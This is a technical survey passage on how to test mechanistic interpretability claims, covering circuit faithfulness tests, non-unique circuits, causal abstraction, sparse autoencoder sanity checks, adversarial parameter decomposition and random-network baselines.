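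Suppose someone explains the four-part network by claiming that A carries X to the output and that B and C are irrelevant. Under this explanation, B and C can take their values from a random input. B then cancels A half the time, and the average score falls to 0.4997. The circuit {A, D}, which kept 96.5% of the score with zero ablation, keeps only 50% here. If the explanation is that A and B both carry X, each can take its value only from an input with the same X. The score then remains 0.9993, so the explanation passes.

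Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes applying the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses. The aim in both cases was to refine an existing explanation, since a drop in performance shows that the explanation is incomplete.

Passing a causal scrubbing test is harder to interpret than failing one. The explanation that every component matters and depends on every detail of the input permits no replacements, so it can't fail. Passing is strong evidence only if the explanation is specific enough to permit many replacements, and causal scrubbing doesn't measure that specificity.

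### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues objected that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a reference point. They designed three statistical tests of whether a circuit does what an ideal circuit should.

In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher on a random input. The circuit fails if its chance of scoring higher differs from 50% by significantly more than 10 percentage points. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's score is still statistically related to the full model's. If it is, the circuit is missing something relevant to the task.

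The minimality test requires an estimate of how much removing an irrelevant connection changes the score. Shi and colleagues estimated this by adding random paths to the circuit and then removing one of the added connections. A circuit fails the test if removing one of its own connections has no more effect than expected from removing an irrelevant one.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from networks built with Tracr, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained transformers: the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, the induction circuit (which continues a repeated sequence), and the greater-than circuit (which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year).

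| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Of the four circuits from trained models, none passed the equivalence test, one passed the independence test and two passed the minimality test. The two circuits that passed any test came from very small transformers.

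The equivalence test is very strict. In the four-part example, {A, D} falls 3.5% short of the full network on both inputs. Because it never scores higher, it would fail as clearly as a far worse circuit. The independence test can be too lenient. {A, D} would pass it even though B is missing, because removing D reduces the output to 0 whatever B does. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference or relationship, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

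The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without making either circuit much less faithful.

In milder tests, all four circuits did much better than random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing an equal number of random connections from the rest of the model.

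Oddly, when the replacement values came from a closely matched prompt, though not when they were zero, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This is probably because a fully ablated model behaves as it would on the other prompt, whereas a partly ablated one must combine conflicting values. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of its quality, as Shi and colleagues conclude.

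### Different circuits for the same computation

If a network contains redundant routes, a search may find a different circuit each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target.

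In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one frequency band in the training data, from rare to common. A fifth condition mixed the bands. For each model and condition, Bayat Makou and colleagues drew three sets of prompts and searched for a circuit with ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections one at a time as long as the output stays close to the full model's.

The resulting circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The difference between bands was small but statistically reliable in every model. Someone who compared only the structures might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

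Tests of the circuits' function gave little support to that conclusion. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found in only one condition to those common to all five, the accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. The connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Circuits from different draws of the same band also worked about equally well on each other's prompts.

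They also replaced the model's internal state at the last token with its state on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched. This is weaker evidence for a shared computation than the transfer results. The replacement worked best in the later layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so the test may show only that the models store answers in a common format.

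Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, so each circuit was necessary as a set. Many circuits can each be necessary in this sense. In the four-part example, removing either {A, D} or {B, D} reduces the score to 0 because both contain D.

The search method also mattered. EAP-IG circuits shared only 28% to 60% of their connections with ACDC circuits of the same size. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits were right on 2% to 15% of prompts, and the ACDC circuits on 88% to 96%. EAP-IG did best on average in *MIB*, so a method's rank on a benchmark may not carry over to another task.

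### Keeping too many connections

A looser test of a circuit can hide these differences. A strict test ablates every connection outside the circuit, but according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most earlier studies kept all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them was in the circuit.

On the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was higher under the looser test than under the stricter one, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest (from about 12% to about 97%). Most of the largest model's performance under the looser test therefore came from connections outside the proposed circuit.

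### A positive control

The finding that the circuits compute the same thing is convincing only if the tests could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known routes to the answer. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

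Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. These six models therefore used different components for the two rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues then applied the original procedure to them:

| Comparison | Shared connections | Transfer |
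|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different draws | 78.9% | accuracy almost unchanged (ratio 0.999) |
| Different rules | 21.1% | no benefit from the other rule's connections (−0.056) |

In the second row, a value of 1 would mean that the connections specific to one rule helped the other rule just as much. The corresponding values for the frequency bands were between 0.81 and 0.97.

The procedure can therefore find a real difference. But the contrast between the two rules was much starker than any likely difference between rare and common words, so the control is weaker evidence that the procedure would detect subtle specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues also did not test whether the models specialise by token position or by features within a component.

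A smaller study of a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave a similar result. Connections specific to one frequency band transferred almost completely, and only one of the five models did significantly better on the band a circuit came from.

### Testing a circuit without assuming it is unique

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) selected circuits by faithfulness, then ran separate tests of necessity, backups and transfer to new material. They looked for the mechanism that makes a model continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with an inanimate cause. In each of four models, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. It contained 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other three.

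Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model, as a test of necessity, reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models. Removing other groups of 20 did far less damage. Another search for a backup, after removing the whole circuit or just its core, did not find a strong one.

Such a search can miss a backup that shares a part with the original circuit. In the four-part example, B can replace A as long as D is present. If a researcher removes {A, D} and searches again, they will find nothing, because the backup also needs D.

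Punzo and colleagues also tested the circuits with different prompts and kinds of answer. The circuits usually still worked when only one of these changed. When both changed, the circuits' accuracy was between 5% and 52%, while the full models still achieved 84% to 94%. The researchers therefore describe the circuits as specific to their task and test conditions, and do not claim to have found the only circuit for the distinction.

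### Many explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that explanations of a network can be far from unique. They trained MLPs on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, one network could have several circuits that made no errors, each circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal behaviour. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

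The four-part example shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its output is D multiplied by a tanh, but D is 1 on every ordinary input, so dividing the tanh by D would give the same result. Setting D to 2 would distinguish the two formulas, because the output would double under one and halve under the other.

Many tests of whether a network implements a given algorithm are based on the theory of *causal abstraction*. The researcher chooses a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. The algorithm counts as a correct description if changing one of its variables always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. Distributed alignment search is one such method and uses a linear mapping.

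In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be any function. They also trained mappings for language models with random weights, which cannot do the IOI task, and these mappings still achieved a perfect score on it.

This is possible because a network's activations usually differ for every input. A flexible enough mapping can identify the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and then set the activations to values that produce the predicted output. In the four-part example, such a mapping could read X from C and make its changes to A and B. The test would succeed, and C would appear to be part of the mechanism.

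Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, blocks the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction alone cannot justify this assumption. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear mapping will miss it.

Another reply is to judge a mapping by its predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that questions about what a system computes are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. A mapping that has only memorised which activations produce which answers should fail on inputs and interventions that were not used to fit it. This test favours simpler mappings without ruling out nonlinear ones in advance, but a mapping could still succeed on new inputs by doing the computation itself. Fitting the same kind of mapping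 to a network with random weights helps to detect this. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm.

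## Learned features and pieces of weights

Attention heads and neurons are parts of a network before anyone analyses it. SAE features, transcoder features and pieces of weights come from a second round of training, in which an optimiser adjusts them until they reproduce the network's activations or outputs. A close match may therefore show only that the optimiser worked. Similarly, a flexible enough mapping can match an algorithm to a network with random weights.

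### Explained variance and true features

No one knows the true features of a language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the right number of features and the right target for how many should be active, then compared every true direction with the closest learned one.

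In one version of the test, some features were far more common than others, as seems true in language models. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Much of this gap arises because some features occur much more often than others. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features produce nearly 60% of the variance, so an SAE can score well while missing almost all the rare features.

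That can't be the whole explanation, because in another version all the features were equally common, and three designs still explained roughly 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features, whereas TopK found 99.9%. TopK permits exactly 20 active features on every input, while BatchTopK permits 20 on average, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to this stricter limit. With 32 times as many directions as dimensions, many wrong dictionaries can rebuild the activations fairly well, and a looser limit allows more of them.

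SAEs that explain nearly the same share of variance can also differ in how well they recover the true features. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, a TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance and a JumpReLU SAE 89%, but the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.50 for the JumpReLU SAE.

### SAEs with random parts

Real activations have no known features to recover, so Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how well an SAE scores if part of it can't learn. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with one of these parts frozen at its random starting values. In a milder version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction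 and 0 means a right angle).

| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test swaps feature values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. To test interpretability, one language model described each feature from examples, and a second used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The SAEs with nearly random decoders scored 0.87 on this second test, and the trained ones scored 0.90.

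The near-matches come mainly from the milder version, which is less restrictive than it seems. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its start and still have one of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this rules out only a close match. Their better evidence is that the editing score fell only to 0.681 when they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which cuts the possible similarity with the useful direction from 0.6 to about 0.3.

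The encoder was also trained in this version, and the interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, which an edit that does nothing would get, because the score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. In Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. In the table, the frozen decoder's score is above 0.5 by about a quarter as much as the trained SAE's, and the frozen encoder's by about two thirds as much.

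An SAE therefore does learn something in training that random parts lack, although the difference looks small on the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement of SAEs.

### The reconstruction error

An SAE never reproduces an activation vector h exactly. If ĥ is its reconstruction, then

h = ĥ + e

where e is the error. An experimenter who replaces h with ĥ changes the model's output before ablating anything. To avoid this, Li and Subramani follow earlier work on circuits of SAE features: they compute e on the clean prompt and add it back as a fixed quantity. The model with the SAEs inserted then gives exactly its original output, and any later change must come from the features that the experimenter altered.

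However, the error may itself carry the behaviour. In the four-part example, suppose an SAE for the sum S = 2(A + B) has learned only A's contribution. It explains 75% of the variance, and the error is 2B. With the error added back, the score is 0.9993, as in the intact network. Setting the learned feature to zero lowers the score only to 0.964, so the feature looks dispensable, but this is because the error still supplies B. If the experimenter removes the error as well, the score is 0.

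Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, show what the features miss. For a single prompt, the researchers start from a replacement model in which transcoder features substitute for the MLPs. They add an error node for any part of an MLP's output that the features don't reproduce, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The resulting model reproduces the original output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are faithful.

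Ameisen and colleagues therefore score the graph by how much of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through features instead of error nodes. In the example above, the feature and the error contribute equally to S, so half of the influence would pass through the feature, even though the feature explains 75% of the variance.

A high score doesn't show that the original network works as the graph describes. To test that, researchers suppress or amplify features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

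Bushnaq and colleagues build similar graphs from pieces of weights. They point out that such graphs are also limited because they record how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them, so no one can compute the output from the graph alone.

### Layers that compensate for each other

When several layers have learned replacements, the replacements can produce the correct output together even if none of them matches the layer it replaces. Suppose a network adds 1 to its input and then doubles the result, so that 3 becomes 4 and then 8. The first replacement adds 2 instead, and the second subtracts 1 before doubling. Together they turn 3 into 5 and then 8, the same output as the network. But if the second replacement receives the network's real intermediate value, 4, it gives 6 instead of 8.

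Bushnaq and colleagues found this in transcoders trained to preserve the final output of a small language model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and gave each transcoder either the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Accurate copies of the MLPs would do about equally well in both conditions. The table shows how much the replacement raised the cross-entropy loss.

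| Condition during training | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The transcoders had learned to correct for a particular pattern of errors, so a low loss under the training condition is weak evidence that each transcoder does what its MLP does. Researchers usually train transcoders to copy each layer's output rather than the final output, so the transcoders can compensate less. Transcoders trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when inserted alone, but by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

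### Dividing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the network's architecture and divides its weights. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces of the form uvᵀ, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact.
2. Train a second network to predict a *causal importance*, g, for every piece at every token position. A value of 0 means that removing the piece there should make no difference, and a value of 1 means that the piece must stay.
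3. Multiply each piece by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask must be 1. If g is 0.3, it can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from its original output.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importances to keep this divergence small for as many choices of r as possible, while making few pieces important.

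No one can try every r, so the training uses two kinds of sample. *Stochastic* masks draw r at random. *Adversarial* masks come from an optimiser that searches for the values of r that do the most damage. The full loss has five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changed output under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changed output under random masks | 0.5 |
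| Importance minimality | too many important pieces at a position | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | pieces that are important at too many positions | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | weights that the pieces leave out | 10⁷ |

The importance term adds up gᵖ over all pieces, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. The frequency term multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + n), where n is the piece's total of gᵖ over the batch of text. For a piece that is fully important at 1,000 positions, the frequency term is about 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or 9,970. For two pieces that are each fully important at 500 positions, it totals about 8,970. Without this term, nothing in training would favour separating two unrelated jobs that fit into one piece.

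### Removable in any combination

It would be simpler to require only that the output stay the same when all the unimportant components are removed together, but Bushnaq and colleagues use a lookup table to show why this is too weak. The table has one component for each training text x, which makes the model give its original output on x when no other component is present. That component counts as important on x and unimportant on all other texts. A final component, counted as unimportant on every text, makes the components sum to the real weights.

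This decomposition sums to the weights, uses one component per text and reproduces every output perfectly. But it contains no information about how the network works, since anyone could construct it from the inputs and outputs alone. It fails the stronger requirement. On text x, the components made for other texts count as unimportant, so the output should stay the same whether they are absent, partly present or fully present, but adding even a few of them would normally ruin it.

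Explanations that meet the stronger requirement can also be combined. If one set of pieces explains the output on x₁ and another explains it on x₂, the two sets together should still give the right output on both texts.

In the four-part example, removing A alone lowers the score by 3.5%. If that loss is acceptable, A can be unimportant as long as B is important, because the score then stays between 0.964 and 0.9993 whatever value A's mask takes. B can also be unimportant if A is important. They can't both be unimportant, because an adversary would set both masks to zero and the output would vanish. Random masks would hardly reveal this problem, because the average score is still about 0.90 when both masks vary independently between 0 and 1.

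The demand therefore rules out omitting both A and B, but gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Giving A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0 incurs the same penalty as the reverse. Giving each an importance of 0.5 would also guarantee a score of at least 0.964. The penalty for this is half that of choosing one of them when p is 2, but 1.5 times as large when p is 0.4. By the end of training, the loss therefore favours choosing one, although nothing in the network determines which. C can be unimportant in every case, and D must be important on every input even though it never varies.

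### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD divided 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces in active use. On average, 205 of these pieces (2.1%) had an importance above zero at each position.

| Pieces present (without the remainder) | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
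| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. By this measure, the increase from 2.71 to 3.02 is large, since the reduced model is only as good as the original was after 8% of its training. The third and fourth rows also show that the "unimportant" pieces affect performance, because the loss is lower when they are partly present than when they are removed.

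Average loss can also hide changed decisions. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) studied how classifiers divided into smaller models handle inputs near the boundary between two classes, where a small change can flip the answer. The divided language transformers mostly kept the original models' decisions on these inputs, but the divided vision models often did not, a difference that overall accuracy can conceal.

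Bushnaq and colleagues then let an adversary choose the masks. The damage grew rapidly with the number of steps in its search:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces makes the model much worse than uniform guessing.

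Tests on particular behaviours give more direct evidence that the pieces matter. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Probability shifted to other closing symbols, which suggests that these pieces help select the right kind of bracket. In the last attention stage, removing every output piece in the proposed circuit except one lowered the probability only to 0.498, but removing that one essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this piece as a kind of bias that keeps activations at their typical size, much like D.

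The same prompt shows how much the masks affect the size of a circuit. When the search used the importances as masks, 14 pieces were enough to predict ">", but this circuit failed completely under adversarial masks. A circuit selected with adversarial masks contained 162 pieces for the same prediction one step earlier in the prompt, after "u".

VPD's results were more stable than the transcoders' when the test conditions changed. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 whether the replaced layers read original or altered activations. The best transcoders raised it by less in the condition they were trained for.

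Separate training runs did not agree closely on the pieces. On average, a piece's best match in another run had a similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. Standard per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 on a similar comparison of their features. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and redundant components such as A and B are one reason it might not have one. But a method that had not found the mechanisms would also produce low agreement.

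It also weakens another of their results. They report that only 2.7% of pieces had more than one match in a larger decomposition, compared with 57% of transcoder features, and conclude that VPD rarely splits one mechanism into several. But a method whose runs seldom match will produce few double matches whether or not it splits mechanisms.

VPD also relies on a second model, a network that predicts the importances. This network has eight layers and, judging by its dimensions, more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It could pass information to the output through its choice of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training with the importances directly as masks gives almost perfect reconstruction, and that this would prove nothing. The adversarial masks are meant to stop the network from passing information this way, so the method's credibility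 depends heavily on how well the decomposition withstands them.

### How much robustness is enough?

Complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose a layer contains 1,000 inactive circuits, and half add 0.01 to some later value while the other half subtract 0.01, so their effects cancel. If an adversary removes all the circuits that subtract, the rest add a total of 5, which could easily change the output. Yet it would be reasonable to leave all 1,000 out of an explanation, since all of them are inactive on this input.

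When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they limit this kind of attack by making the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. A mask tuned to the noise in one text should do little damage on the others, so serious damage across the batch is more likely to reflect a systematic fault. By this reasoning, a divergence of 25 over 128 texts is worrying. The adversary could still tune its masks to those particular texts, however, and applying the masks to new texts would show how general the fault is.

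Bushnaq and colleagues propose a practical standard: a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the ablations that someone is likely to perform, on the inputs that matter to them. For example, a researcher who removes the pieces important for biology needs the model to behave normally on other subjects, but does not need every possible set of pieces to be removable. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but it makes faithfulness relative to the intended uses. A decomposition could meet it and still miss a mechanism that nobody thought to test. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be, and suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

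### The case for native neurons

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the search for learned components rests on a mistake. Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In Cammarata's view, most of these mixtures have an ordinary explanation, so researchers can study the neurons directly without training a second model. Cammarata works at Goodfire, as does half of the VPD team.

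The argument begins with InceptionV1, an early image classifier that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. A famous circuit in the original model seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, which would make it a bystander like C.

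The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two *poles*. In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Apparent mixtures often turn out to be extensions of one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one job.

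Other work adds causal tests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In a task that went from a city to its state to the state's capital, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps and could change the answer by steering them.

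In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token. Their model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its MLP blocks at a time. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks raised the loss by 2.9%.

Critics were not persuaded that this makes large models understandable. The news site Newsroom America (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. These objections concern how much remains to be explained, and most neurons could still have a clear main function.

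Later measurements partly support this concern. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of one token may therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if every neuron has a readable label.

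The choice of texts matters too, because a neuron that has one function on ordinary text might have another on text that no one examined. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations.

Neurons may not be the right components even in a network without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can store features at right angles to each other without aligning them with its neurons. If two neurons store one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, although there is a dimension for each and so no superposition. A researcher would still need to find the right directions.

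Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as when they are active. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when it is active for a password-cracking tool and when it is active for the author of a Gospel, so it looks like a mixture of concepts if one considers only when it is active.

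They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Such neurons are readable and contribute to the answer, but like A and B, few are necessary alone. Native neurons remove one source of doubt, because no optimiser fitted them to the network's behaviour, but only an ablation can show whether the behaviour depends on a given neuron.

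## Checks that separate sensitivity from necessity

If changing a component changes the output, the component may be necessary. But the replacement value may also have been misleading, or the component may belong to a part of the network that every behaviour uses. If the output stays the same, another component may have filled in. Ten checks help to tell these cases apart:

1. State the claim in full, with the component, the inputs, the replacement value and the contrast.
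2. Run both noising and denoising.
3. Remove suspected substitutes together.
4. Vary the replacement value and its strength, or dose.
5. Compare the result with random components of the same size and with an untrained network.
6. Test whether other behaviours survive.
7. Check that the output is still well formed.
8. Use held-out inputs and report the uncertainty.
9. Decide in advance which result would refute the claim.
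10. Try the method on a network whose mechanism is known.

Most of these checks only require more runs of the network. Removing components in combination and building a network with a known mechanism take more work.

### Stating the claim, removing and restoring

"D is necessary" could mean several things. A more precise claim is "With A, B and C intact, setting D to zero lowers the average score from 0.9993 to 0", which a single experiment could refute. Writing the claim out this way is easy and keeps readers from mistaking a result about one replacement value for a claim about all of them, but it doesn't help if the summary that most people read omits the qualifications.

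Running both noising and denoising roughly doubles the work, but noising alone will miss components that back each other up, and denoising alone will miss components that depend on each other. Researchers also need to report which direction they used, because two papers can give different "effects" for the same connection without contradicting each other. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measure the effect of giving a component its corrupted value in a clean run, and point out that the work behind several popular circuit-finding methods commonly measured the reverse.

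Both experiments can also miss the same component. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three components. Removing one leaves two, so the behaviour survives. Restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back. All three components therefore look irrelevant in both experiments.

Removing suspected substitutes together solves this problem if the researcher suspects the right ones. Twenty suspected components form only 190 pairs, so the researcher can test every pair. But removing a large enough set will damage almost any behaviour, so the researcher needs to compare the result with the effect of removing other sets of the same size.

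Changing a component by different amounts can reveal a connection even when nobody knows about the substitute. The table gives the score in the four-part example as A moves from its normal value to its opposite, with B intact.

| Value of A | X | 0.5X | 0 | −0.5X | −X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9993 | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.762 | 0 |

The same changes to C would leave the score at 0.9993. The steep fall beyond zero shows that the output can depend on A, a dependence that a gradient or a zero ablation barely reveals. The fall doesn't show that A is necessary, since a component that is inactive in ordinary runs could produce a similar curve.

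In real models, the dose can change which components seem important. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and searched GPT-2 small for a circuit each time. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between them varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Testing five doses with three kinds of replacement takes fifteen times as many runs as a single ablation, and it still doesn't determine which dose is right for the claim.

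### Random components and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. A network with random weights is such a system. The paper proposes running the same analysis on B random networks and calculating

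p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely match the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. The test requires no retraining. Some variants, such as randomising one block of the network or rotating the activations at random, take no more compute than a single run.

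The paper applied this test to linear probes, with 100 random networks for each experiment:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | every layer does better | no layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | much larger effects | only the middle layers do better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | R² of about 0.45 before the first layer | the last layers do better |

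In the last experiment, the random networks kept the trained token vectors, and a probe on their final layer still reached an R² of about 0.38. Most of the geographical information was therefore available before the model had done any processing. The test measures only what the trained layers add, so a layer without a significant advantage over the random networks may still contain the information, much of which can pass through random layers intact.

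Even a clear advantage over random networks shows only that training made a property easier to read. To test whether the model uses the property, the researcher has to intervene and compare the effect with that of random components of the same type, in the same layer, whose removal changes the activations by a similar amount. The size of the change has to match because two directions can both have length 1, but if the activations have a value of 10 along one and 1 along the other, erasing the first changes the activations ten times as much. Random directions can also be a weak comparison, because most of them may have little to do with the behaviour. The SAEs with frozen random parts were a stronger comparison because they kept much of the original training procedure.

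*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- The estimate may change with other prompts, random seeds or settings.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit poorly.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
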